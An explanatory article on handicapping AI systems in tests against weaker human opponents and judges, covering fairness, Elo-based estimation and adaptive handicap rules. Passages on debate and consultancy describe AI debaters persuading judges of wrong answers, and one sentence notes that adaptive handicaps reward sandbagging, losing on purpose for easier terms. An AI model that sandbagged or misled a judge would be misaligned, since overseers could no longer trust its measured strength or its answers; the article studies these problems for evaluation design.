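# Handicaps in tests of a stronger AI system against weaker human opponents and judges

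## What a handicap is and when a test is fair

A handicap is a disadvantage given to the stronger side in a contest, or an advantage given to the weaker side, to offset a difference in strength. Racehorses carry extra weight, and chess masters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries played amateurs without a pawn or a knight so that the amateurs would bet on the game. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to use handicaps because the systems are now much stronger on many tasks than the people available to test them. A contest on level terms gives little information when the same side nearly always wins.

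If a system wins 99 contests out of 100, it is clearly the stronger side, but the score gives only a rough estimate of how much stronger. A standard 95% confidence interval puts its true winning rate between about 94.6% and 99.97%, or between about 17 and nearly 4,000 wins for every loss. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to express differences in strength and on which 400 points correspond to expected odds of 10 to 1, the gap could be anywhere from roughly 500 points to more than 1,400. If the same system split 100 contests evenly under some handicap, the uncertainty at that handicap would shrink to about 70 points either way. The lopsided score also doesn't show why the system wins, which could be, for example, because it knows more or only because it types faster.

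People take part in these tests as opponents, who compete against the system, or as judges, who decide which side wins or which answer is right. A handicap can help either.

### Forms of handicap

People think under limits of time, computation and communication that machines need not share. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) builds a general account of human minds on these limits. Several handicaps impose one of them on the machine. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained an agent to play *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast console fighting game, and delayed each of its actions so that it reacted no faster than a person can. An average person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, while the agent without the delay needed 17. In a contest of argument, message length matters too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans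 in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that averaged 294 words a reply, against 54 for elite competitive debaters. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and writing speed. To limit computation, a tester can cap the number of positions that a chess program examines before each move.

Other handicaps change what each side starts with. In an odds game of chess, the stronger side starts without a piece, such as a knight. A tester can also withhold information, as DeepMind did when it made AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, move a camera around the map like a human player. In many experiments with judges, the AI has information that the judge lacks. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two AI debaters read a text and the judge sees only the transcript of their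 argument. Letting the judge read part of the text would handicap the debaters.

The burden of proof is a handicap that only makes sense before a judge. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that in law, when the evidence does not settle a fact, the rules determine which party bears the consequences, and a criminal court must acquit unless the prosecution meets a high threshold. A judge of an AI system can likewise reject its answer until the system has made the case for it. Experimenters can also give the judge more argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained a model with debates before an AI judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, the model came close to the accuracy it reached with the ordinary one, provided the first debater got an extra turn for rebuttal.

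### Equal conditions and equal chances

A test can be fair in the sense that both sides compete under the same conditions, or in the sense that both have the same chance of winning. A race between a child and an Olympic sprinter is fair in the first sense if they start together, and a long enough head start for the child makes it fair in the second. A handicap gives up equal conditions to get equal chances. Arguments about whether a test was fair often go wrong because people mean different things by the word.

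Most guidance on comparing people with AI systems is about testing them under equal conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that researchers match the human and machine tests as closely as possible, down to the individual trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. If the human participants are poorly supported, the resulting low baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

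Even under matched conditions, the tester's choices, such as the time limit, can decide the winner. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating AI research papers, gave people and OpenAI's o1 model similar instructions and materials. The model led in the early hours, perhaps because people were still digesting the paper, but people overtook it after 24 hours. The model would therefore have won a test with a ten-hour limit and lost one with a 36-hour limit. With newer systems the crossover would come at a different time, but the tester would still have to choose how long to give both sides.

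### Seven dimensions of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews complaints about famous matches between people and game programs and breaks equal conditions down into seven dimensions. Input fairness concerns what each side perceives. For example, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 received the health and attack value of every unit in sight, which a human player gets only by clicking on units one at a time. Output fairness concerns the available actions and the speed and precision with which each side can perform them. Experience fairness concerns how long each side has played, and knowledge fairness concerns what others have compiled for it, such as a book of chess openings.

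Compute fairness concerns processing power. Canaan and colleagues found no satisfactory unit for it, because it is hard to separate the watts a brain uses for the game from those it uses to run the body, and counting positions searched tends to favour the computer heavily. Psychological fairness covers fear and fatigue, which currently affect only the human side. Common-sense fairness concerns everyday knowledge, which usually gives people the advantage. Someone who has never seen a particular video game will still guess that coins are worth collecting and dragons are dangerous.

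People treat the dimensions on this list inconsistently. Sports officials use weight classes and doping bans to regulate the input and output dimensions among humans, but treat the others as part of a player's skill. Spectators who praise a grandmaster for calculating further ahead may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history. This is hard to dispute if fairness means equality on all seven dimensions at once, but human contests fail that standard too, since no two grandmasters have read the same books or slept equally well. If two players did match in knowledge, experience, computation and nerves, a contest between them would have little left to measure. The argument is stronger against its actual target, the inference from a win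 at one game to human-level intelligence. Canaan and colleagues add that unfair benchmarks are still valuable.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a more usable standard, based on a distinction from cognitive science. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does under the constraints of the moment. By this standard, testers should equalise the constraints that hide the competence they are interested in. They can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the person, or fit the task to each. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees raised among English speakers. They do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim still failed to master the syntax, which strengthened the case for a real difference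 in linguistic ability between chimpanzees and humans.

Which conditions need matching depends on the question. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares how efficiently systems learn, so it requires a shared set of tasks, a fixed level of skill and comparable prior knowledge. Under that approach, a comparison of maximum skill is not a comparison of intelligence. The impossibility claim does not apply to equal chances of winning, because a tester can give two very different players a 50% chance each without making them alike in any respect, as long as the handicap can be adjusted in small enough steps.

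### What the handicap is for

The simplest use of a handicap is to measure the gap between two players in pieces, seconds or words. The measure is the equalising handicap, at which each side scores 50% on average. Chess players once graded amateurs by the odds they needed against a master, calling them, for example, a "rook player" or a "pawn and move player". For this purpose the conditions can be as artificial as the tester likes, as long as they are the same for everyone on the scale.

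Finding the source of an advantage is harder, because the tester has to remove the suspected cause and leave everything else unchanged. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to targets of 51 words and 92 seconds a message, its advantage over debaters they had coached against it fell from 4.1 percentage points of attitude change to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it delivered. But the study applied both limits together, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from length and how much from speed.

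A handicap may also remove more than the tester intended. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that trained agents played much worse at delays of around six to ten frames, or 100 to 170 milliseconds. The researchers suspected that the delay had also made learning harder by separating actions from their rewards. Firoiu and colleagues later gave their agent a model that predicts the state in which a delayed action will take effect. Against the top player in the United Kingdom, a delayed agent without this model lost all six of its games, while agents with it won five of fifteen under the same delay or a slightly longer one. Fifteen games is a small sample, but part of the decline that seemed to come from human-like reaction times was probably due to the lack of such a model.

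The remaining purpose of a handicap is to keep a persuasive system from leading someone to act on a wrong answer. Researchers mostly study two protocols. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them, so the judge has a second expert's help against the first. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that when humans played the experts, human judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies. When AI systems of the time played the experts, accuracy was about the same under both protocols, at 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, at least partly because those systems were poor at arguing for a wrong answer.

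### Different targets for opponents and judges

Against an opponent, the natural target is a 50% win rate. Neither side can then count on winning, and a game gives the most information about the rating gap when its outcome is most uncertain.

When a judge decides the winner, the win may be undeserved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) therefore separates win rate, which is how often the judge picks a particular debater's answer, from judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct one. Debaters in those experiments were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, so a win rate reflects both skill and the luck of the assignment. Skill can also outweigh the merits of a case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) expects stronger debaters to win even in situations that favour their weaker opponent, as stronger human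 players do in Go.

Applying the 50% target to a judge can make the judge less accurate. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and wins each time a judge accepts its answer. A perfect judge would give it 80 wins. A tester who considers that too one-sided might tighten the handicap, with shorter arguments or a higher burden of proof, until the system wins only 50. Even if the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers, the other 30 rejections must be of right ones, so the judge errs in at least 30% of cases. The judge could easily do worse. If ten wrong answers are accepted, only 40 right ones are, and the judge makes 50 mistakes, compared with 20 for a judge who accepts every answer without reading it.

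Even when the AI is right exactly half the time, its win rate does not show how accurate the judge is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures judge accuracy by giving equal weight to cases where a consultant defends the correct answer and cases where it defends an incorrect one. With that weighting, the consultant would win 50% of the time under a perfect judge, a judge who tossed a coin, or a judge who got every case wrong.

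In a test with a judge, the sensible handicap is the one that leads the judge to make the fewest mistakes, or the fewest serious ones. Raising the burden of proof reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. Criminal courts accept that trade because they consider convicting an innocent person the worse error. A tester who considers both errors equally bad has reason to raise the burden only if doing so reduces the total number of errors.

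### Fixed and adaptive handicaps

Whatever the target, the tester has to aim at it from an uncertain estimate of relative strength. A fixed handicap is one that the tester sets before the test and leaves unchanged whatever the results: the program plays the whole match without a knight. An adaptive handicap changes during the test by a rule that responds to results. The system might lose ten seconds a move after every win and get them back after every loss. If the first estimate was wrong, a fixed handicap stays wrong. An adaptive one can correct the error, though it may also overreact to a lucky streak, and it rewards sandbagging, which here means losing on purpose to obtain easier terms. (A trial match to choose a fixed handicap invites the same trick.)

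Adapting a handicap requires results, which may come late. The feedback delay is the number of rounds, or the time, between a contest and when its true result can change the handicap. In chess this delay is almost zero. When a judge decides the contest, the verdict is immediate, but it may take months to find out whether it was right.

Hackenburg and colleagues faced a mild form of delay when they limited message length. Their models obeyed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers recomputed the target each day from the average length so far, and each correction came after the behaviour it was meant to correct. These corrections were based on message length, not on who was winning, and were meant to bring a fixed handicap closer to its intended size. Their follow-up survey shows a much longer delay. Among the conversations they could survey again, the AI led human persuaders by 5.6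 points of attitude change immediately afterwards and by 1.5 points five to ten months later. A tester who cares about lasting persuasion but adjusts the handicap every day has only the early figure to use. If the true result never becomes known, an adaptive rule can use only a substitute, usually the judge's own verdict, which a persuasive system can influence.

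## Models for estimating relative strength and setting a handicap

To choose a handicap, a tester has to estimate how much stronger the AI is than its opponent and how much the handicap will cost it, both in the same unit. The Elo scale provides one. If the AI's rating is $d$ points above its opponent's, its expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a single number describes each player's strength and that only the difference between two players' numbers matters. If A wins three games against B for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A should win nine against C for every loss.

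A tester can estimate the rating gap from results by inverting the formula. An AI that scores a fraction $p$ against one opponent has an estimated lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, so 75 wins in 100 games give an estimated lead of 191 points. Against several opponents of known strength, the best estimate is the rating at which the AI's expected scores add up to its actual total score.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, rated large language models by having them play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. The engine's first level is rated about 250 on chess.com's scale, and each further level adds 125 points. The researchers treated these ratings as fixed and solved for each model's rating. They added 35 points because the models always played Black. With that adjustment, OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, was rated 758, compared with an average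 of 611 for chess.com users.

### Adding the handicap

A handicap enters the formula as a deduction from the gap:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(d-h)/400}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of rating points by which the handicap reduces the AI's effective rating. An AI that is 400 points stronger and gives a handicap worth 200 points should still score 76%. The equalising handicap has $h = d$.

Testers rarely know $h$ in advance, but they can find the equalising handicap without it by playing games at several handicaps and seeing where the score crosses 50%. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) did this in *SAI* with a program for Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, which testers can change in small steps to adjust the handicap.

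For any position, SAI estimates how its chance of winning would change if it had $x$ extra points:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + x)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the program's expected lead in points, and $\beta$ measures how sharply each point changes its chances of winning. This is the Elo formula with the handicap measured in Go points, each equal to about $174\beta$ rating points.

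Morandin and colleagues took three strong versions of the program and had each play itself and three weaker versions on a small 9×9 board. The weakest was still better than a strong amateur. The table shows the strong versions' average winning percentage, with each side playing Black half the time.

| Penalty points for the strong version | Against itself | Against the best weaker version | Against the middle one | Against the weakest |
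|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 50.6 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 16.4 |

Interpolating between the rows gives an equalising handicap of about 2.2 points against the best of the weaker versions, 6.0 against the middle one and 6.5 against the weakest. The last two handicaps differ by only half a point, even though the win rates without a handicap, 81% and 97%, correspond to leads of roughly 255 and 600 rating points.

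### Why lopsided results are uninformative

Suppose there are no draws and the AI wins each game with probability $p$. Let $S$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the result, which measures how well a given gap explains it, is $S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)$. When $d$ changes slightly, this changes at the rate

$$\frac{\ln 10}{400}(S - p)$$

The average square of this rate is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. The average square of $S - p$ is the variance of a single win-or-lose result, which is $p(1-p)$. The information from each game is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, and the standard error after $n$ games is about

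$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

At a 50% score, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25, and 100 games give a standard error of about 35 rating points. At 99%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 and the standard error is about 175. Reducing it to 35 would take around 2,500 games. The estimate at 99% is less precise because it depends on a single loss. If the AI had lost twice, the estimated gap would drop from 798 points to 676, whereas going from 50 wins to 51 moves it by only 7. If the AI wins all 100 games, there is no finite estimate, because a larger gap always fits the result better.

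By the same formula, a rough first guess at the handicap is good enough for measuring the gap in strength, though not for giving both sides an equal chance. If the handicap is 191 points too small, the AI scores 75% and the standard error after 100 games is 40 points instead of 35. If it is 382 points too small, the AI scores 90% and the standard error is 58 points.

In the o3 tests, the model played about 33 games at each of six engine levels. By this calculation, the games at levels 4 and 5 supplied more than half the information about its rating, while those at level 10, where it scored 3%, supplied only about 3% of the information.

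These standard errors apply to $d - h$, the gap that remains after the handicap. A tester who wants to estimate $d$ itself must also account for uncertainty in the handicap's value. If that value has a standard error of 100 points, 100 even games give a combined error of about 106, and playing thousands more would barely reduce it. Stating the result in the handicap's own units, such as "even at six points", avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to that handicap.

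### The prices of stones, points and time

In Go, the difference between two players' amateur ranks sets the handicap. One rank is worth about one stone on the full 19×19 board, so a player four ranks stronger lets the opponent start with four stones on the board. When the difference is one rank, the weaker player takes Black and gives no komi. The rule does not hold for professional ranks, which reward tournament achievements and can differ by less than a third of a stone. On a 9×9 board, a stone is worth about six ranks, because the game is shorter and the stronger player has fewer moves to catch up.

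Testers can also measure one handicap in units of another. Morandin and colleagues had strong versions of their Go program play White against the weakest version. The games were about even when Black moved first and White received half a point. When Black instead started with two stones on the board and White moved first, White needed about 10.5 points for the games to be even. Two stones were therefore worth about ten points more than the first move. A tester could measure the value of missing chess pieces in the same way, using odds games such as those that the program Leela plays against people.

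*Fair time handicaps*, an analysis on the chess site Lichess, uses a natural experiment to measure the effect of a time handicap. In the site's tournaments, players can choose to halve their own clock before a game. The analyst started with tens of thousands of games, kept those in which only the stronger player had done so and both players were rated between 1500 and 2300, and compared the results with those the ratings implied. Halving the clock lowered the stronger player's performance by the equivalent of 155 rating points in five-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 293 in one-minute games. Players presumably halved their clocks when they expected it to do them little harm, so an imposed handicap of the same size might have a larger effect.

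The analyst then wanted a handicap for any rating gap in games over a physical board, with four minutes per player plus two seconds a move, which required larger time differences than the data contained. The analyst fitted a curve to the three estimates of the rating points lost when a player's time is halved, then applied the halving repeatedly, after adding 30 seconds to both clocks for the time it takes to move the pieces by hand. By this estimate, halving a player's time once offsets a gap of 156 points, and halving it twice offsets 343. The second figure relies on the assumption, which the data don't test, that a player already short of time loses as much from another halving as a player in a shorter game where both sides started with equal time.

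Five friends tried the handicaps in a tournament of 20 games. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger player had 61 seconds against four minutes. The stronger players scored 10½ out of 20, almost exactly the target, but the standard error for 20 games is about 78 rating points, so the handicaps could easily have been wrong by 100. The evidence that the handicaps had some effect is somewhat better. In the 12 games with a rating gap of about 200 or more, the stronger players scored 6½, compared with about 9.3 expected without handicaps.

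### Prices that depend on the players

The SAI results rule out the simplest use of the handicap term, which is to give each unit a constant value, such as 100 rating points for each point of komi. The first two penalty points lowered the strong versions' performance by about 205 rating points against an equal opponent and about 130 against the weakest version, but had no measurable effect against the middle one. Going from six points to eight lowered it by about 180 rating points against an equal opponent, 385 against the weakest and 495 against the middle one. Differences of 300 points are too large to be noise, although noise explains some of the variation, especially in the first row, for which the researchers played 100 games per setting before deciding that the results varied too much and moving to 400.

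Estimates differ even for the value of moving first in chess, which is about the smallest handicap there is. The Lichess analyst found it worth 15 rating points in that site's games. Kolasani and colleagues used 35, based on an analysis in which White scored about 54% against equal opponents, though a 54% score corresponds to 28 points under the Elo formula. None of these figures comes from games between language models and engines.

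The effect of a handicap also depends on how well the stronger side plays from behind. A program that maximises its chance of winning can play badly in a nearly lost position, because it gives every move about the same low chance of winning. SAI has a setting that makes it evaluate such positions as if they were closer to even. With two black stones on the board and 6.5 points for White, two of the three strong versions won less than 5% of their games against the weakest version. With the setting switched on, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third, which had done better without the setting, did not improve. A tester who chooses a handicap using a program unprepared for handicap play may therefore set it too low for a program that has been prepared.

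### When one number does not describe strength

A single rating fits the o3 results badly. A rating of 758 implies that the model, playing Black, should have scored about 94% against the engine's first level and 46% against its fifth, but it scored 82% and 72%. When estimated separately for each level, its rating rises from about 545 at level 1 to about 950 at level 5. Grok 3 Mini, the other model that played all of the first five levels, shows the same pattern over a range of about 300 points.

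One likely cause is that Kolasani and colleagues counted a game as lost when the model failed to reply in time. A model that times out loses regardless of its opponent, so its scores against weak engines are lower than the formula predicts. The engine levels may also be less than 125 points apart when the opponent is a language model. The formula gives o3's pooled rating a 95% interval of only about ±65 points, but that interval assumes the formula is correct and accounts only for chance.

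Ratings fail more seriously when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of ratings can represent this, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Morandin and colleagues found such triples among their networks, more often among the stronger ones, although some researchers had argued that in games like Go they should become rare as skill increases.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could not see KataGo's weights, but they could run it on any position, and it did not change during the training. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary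 wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to detect is about to be captured.

On the Elo scale, the adversary would need a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, which is already far above the best professionals', and also a rating below an amateur's. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this contradiction, because an adversary that also beat everyone else might simply have been a better Go player. Human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer. Judging by KataGo's rating, such a person would need a large handicap, but they need none. Five other strong programs, including SAI, share the weakness, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

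*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to defend the Go program KataGo against adversaries, which are programs trained to exploit its weaknesses. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the original attack, which its developer had already begun doing. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of its games. A newer KataGo still lost 56% of its games to another adversary, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The second defence alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network. New adversaries beat both, usually with variants of the original ring-shaped trap.

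The second defence did help when the program searched more deeply. One new adversary won 81% of its games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Cutting search eightfold therefore lowered the program's strength against this opponent by about 800 rating points. Limiting search as a handicap may thus weaken the program in a specific way that only some opponents can exploit.

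A single Elo rating may still predict results well enough to set a handicap when human opponents play the AI normally and only a few times. The adversaries needed a great deal of access to a program that stayed the same while they trained. The rating is much less reliable when human opponents can study the system at length or learn from someone who has.

### Separate pools, learning and extrapolation

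The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would change nothing. Ratings from two pools of players are comparable only if enough games connect the pools. Ratings of 1800 on Lichess, on chess.com and from a chess federation are therefore on three different scales. The language models' ratings depend on the engine manual's estimates of how each skill level performs on chess.com, and an error in those estimates would shift every model's rating. Researchers who give Elo ratings to models that oversee other models have to make the same kind of connection between scales.

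The choice of opponents within a pool can also distort ratings. If developers test each new version of a program only against the previous one, the sum of the gains tends to overstate the total improvement. Morandin and colleagues tried to avoid this by playing about 13,000 different pairings among roughly 1,000 networks. The ratings of their last networks still looked inflated, possibly because those networks had mostly played weaker ones.

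Fitting a rating to a series of games also assumes that the players stay the same throughout, but people learn from one game to the next. Morandin and colleagues arranged a match between SAI and Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, in which SAI took two more penalty points after each win. SAI won the first three games, at zero, two and four points. When Oh resigned the third, he judged that two more points would have been enough for him to win it. In the fourth game he had those two points, repeated the opening moves of the third, and won. Both the larger handicap and what he had learned from the previous game contributed to the result, and no formula can separate their effects from a single win. In the fifth game the players swapped colours, the penalty stayed at six points, and SAI won by a point and a half.

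Extrapolating to untested handicaps or opponents adds another source of error, which more games at the tested levels do not remove. For example, Morandin and colleagues found that the strong versions' lead over the middle weaker version fell from about 290 rating points at a handicap of two penalty points to 180 at four. If they had stopped there and extrapolated at that rate, they would have estimated the equalising handicap at a little over seven points. In the games they played, it was six, and at a little over seven the strong versions would probably have won about one game in six.

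Kolasani and colleagues tested o3 against the tenth engine level because it had done so well against the fifth. Its score fell only from 82% to 72% over the first five levels, but it scored just 3% at level 10. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about 50%. The Elo formula, fitted to only the first five levels, predicts about 2%, so it extrapolated well here even though it fitted the individual levels poorly.

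Evaluators can place an AI that no person can beat on a human rating scale only through a chain of other programs, each strong enough to win some games against the next. If every link rests on 100 even games, ten links give a standard error of about 110 Elo points, which is tolerable. But the calculation assumes that strength against programs carries over to strength against people. That assumption can fail badly, as it does for the Go adversaries, which beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. Evaluators can test it directly with a few games between the AI and the intended opponents, at handicaps above and below the estimate.

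## Models of fixed and adaptive handicaps when results arrive late

The simplest rule for an adaptive handicap is

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + K\left(S_n - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $h_n$ is the handicap in game $n$, in rating points, $S_n$ is the AI's score in that game and $K$ is the step size. A win raises the handicap by $K/2$, a loss lowers it by $K/2$ and a draw leaves it alone. Golf handicaps and racehorses' weights also follow results, under more elaborate rules, and in 2019 the handicap in the Go match between Lee Sedol and the program HanDol changed from game to game.

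### Speed and noise

Let $r_n$ be the gap that remains after the handicap in game $n$, which is zero when the handicap is exactly right. Near zero, each point of remaining gap changes the AI's expected score by $\ln 10/1600$, or about a seventh of a percentage point. The rule responds by moving the handicap $K$ times as far, so on average

$$r_{n+1} = (1-a)\,r_n, \qquad a = \frac{K\ln 10}{1600}$$

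With $K = 32$, a step size used in chess ratings, $a$ is 0.046 and the rule removes about 5% of the error after each game. The adjustment time, usually measured as $1/a$, is then about 22 games, after which roughly a third of the error is left. With $K = 400$, $a$ is 0.58 and the adjustment time is about 2 games.

The faster rule is also much noisier. Even when the handicap is right, each win or loss pushes it $K/2$ points away, and the rule then has to bring it back. In the long run the handicap scatters around the right value with a standard deviation of

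$$\frac{K/2}{\sqrt{a(2-a)}}$$

This error is about 53 points at $K = 32$ and 220 at $K = 400$. An error of 53 points gives the AI a 42% or 58% chance of winning, depending on its direction, which most people would accept as an even game. An error of 220 points gives it a 22% or 78% chance.

These figures come from a linear approximation, which overstates how fast the rule corrects large errors. One game moves the handicap by at most $K/2$, so at $K = 32$ an error of 600 points takes at least 38 games to remove. The approximation is more accurate for the scatter. For $K = 400$, calculating the scatter from the Elo formula itself, without draws, gives 212 points.

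### Staircases and Bayesian procedures

If there are no draws, the handicap rule above is a staircase, a procedure long used in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. To find the faintest tone that a listener can hear, for example, an experimenter can lower the volume after every tone the listener detects and raise it by the same amount after every miss. The volume then hovers around the level that the listener hears half the time.

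The tester can also set a staircase to target other success rates. If 0.75 replaces ½ in the rule, a win raises the handicap by $K/4$ and a loss lowers it by $3K/4$, and these balance when the AI wins three games in four. Or the tester can raise the handicap only after two wins in a row and lower it after any loss. The steps then balance when the AI has a one-half chance of winning two games in a row, which means it wins about 71% of games. Requiring three wins in a row gives about 79%.

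A judge who tosses a coin between two debaters is right half the time, so a tester measuring how much help a judge needs should aim for an accuracy above 50%, such as 75%. The staircase then has to adjust based on whether the judge was right, so the tester must know the correct answers.

A Bayesian procedure starts with a probability for every possible value of the equalising handicap. After each game, it multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed result if that value were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The tester sets the next game's handicap near the middle of the new distribution and stops when the distribution is narrow enough. Early results therefore move the handicap much further than later ones.

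The table shows the typical error of the handicap under each method, in rating points, when the first estimate has a standard error of 200 points. It uses the same linear approximation.

| Games played | Fixed | $K = 32$ | $K = 400$ | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 161 | 221 | 123 |
| 20 | 200 | 92 | 221 | 72 |
| 100 | 200 | 53 | 221 | 34 |

At $K = 400$ the adaptive rule does slightly worse than keeping the first guess, and it would help only if that guess were off by more than about 220 points. The Bayesian procedure does best throughout, but it assumes that neither side's strength changes. After 100 games a new result barely changes its estimate, so it would adjust slowly if an opponent found a weakness in the AI. The $K = 32$ rule would still adjust as fast as it did at the start.

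### Comparing systems and reading the result

Under the adaptive rule, the AI's total score over $n$ games is always

$$\frac{n}{2} + \frac{h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}}{K}$$

Two systems of very different strength can therefore both finish near 50%, so the tester has to compare their handicaps instead. The final handicap is a poor measure because it depends so much on the last few games. A better method is to fit the Elo formula to all the results, using the handicap that applied in each game. Changes in the handicap then add little error. At $K = 400$, the average game supplies about 77% of the information of an even game, so 100 games give a standard error of about 40 points, compared with 35 for 100 even games.

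That fit requires a rating value for every handicap the rule used, and those values vary with the players. A fixed handicap avoids the problem if every system faces the same one. Anyone can compare one system's 62 wins in 100 games without a knight with another's 54, and no conversion is needed. But one handicap cannot suit systems that are far apart in strength. If two systems differ by 400 points and the handicap makes the weaker one even with the opponent, the stronger one should score 91%.

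A fixed handicap also makes it easier to see whether people are learning, because a change in the handicap cannot explain any improvement in their results during the match. When Oh Chimin beat SAI, the handicap had changed, so that could have been the reason.

### What a delay does

So far each result has arrived before the next game. If it arrives $m$ rounds late, the rule has to use an older score:

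$$h_{n+1} = h_n + K\left(S_{n-m} - \tfrac12\right)$$

and the average error follows $r_{n+1} = r_n - a\,r_{n-m}$. A fixed handicap is unaffected, because the tester can collect the results whenever they come.

The same equation occurs in population biology, where this year's growth can depend on how crowded a species was some years ago. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied when such systems return to equilibrium. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the exact condition, which in the notation used here is

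$$0 < a < 2\cos\frac{m\pi}{2m+1} = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4m+2}$$

If $a$ is above the limit, the corrections make the error grow. The table converts the limit into the largest step size at which the error still settles.

| Delay in rounds | Limit on $a$ | Largest $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about 1,390 |
| 1 | 1 | 695 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 429 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 309 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 104 |
| 30 | 0.051 | 36 |

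A rule with $K = 400$ settles with a delay of two rounds but oscillates with a delay of three. With $K = 32$, it settles with delays of up to 33 rounds.

The handicap oscillates because the rule corrects the same error several times. Suppose the handicap starts 100 points too low, $K$ is 400 and the delay is three rounds. The first four games take place before any result can change the handicap. By the sixth game, the handicap is almost right. But the results still arriving are from games played at the old handicap, so the rule continues to raise it. It is 130 points too high by the eighth game and 155 by the ninth. It then falls until it is about 220 points too low.

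On the actual Elo curve, the swings eventually stop growing because a single result can move the handicap by at most 200 points. If luck plays no part, the handicap settles into a cycle of about 14 games, moving between roughly 400 points too low and 400 too high. The AI's chance of winning swings between about 91% and 9%. Over a whole cycle it still wins half its games, so a tester who looks only at the total would think the handicap was working.

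A rule can also meet the condition but still be useless in practice. At $K = 400$, a delay of one round raises the scatter from about 220 points to 316. With a delay of two rounds, the linear approximation gives about 800, which is too large for the approximation to hold. Delay has much less effect at the smaller step size of $K = 32$, where the scatter rises from 53 points to 56 with a delay of two rounds, 68 with ten and 93 with twenty.

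### Ways to cope with late results

Taking smaller steps is the easiest remedy. To approach the right handicap without overshooting, even on average, $a$ must be no larger than

$$\frac{m^m}{(m+1)^{m+1}}$$

This requires a $K$ of at most 103 for a delay of two rounds and at most 73 for three, about a quarter of the largest $K$ at which the handicap still settles. Keeping $K$ this low slows adjustment, which takes about ten games at $K = 73$.

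The tester can also play a batch of games at one handicap, wait for all the results and then adjust once, using the average score. Each adjustment then uses results from the current handicap, so a large step is safe again, and averaging reduces the noise. With $K = 400$ and batches of ten, the scatter falls from about 220 points to 70. But if each result takes three months, the tester can make only four adjustments a year.

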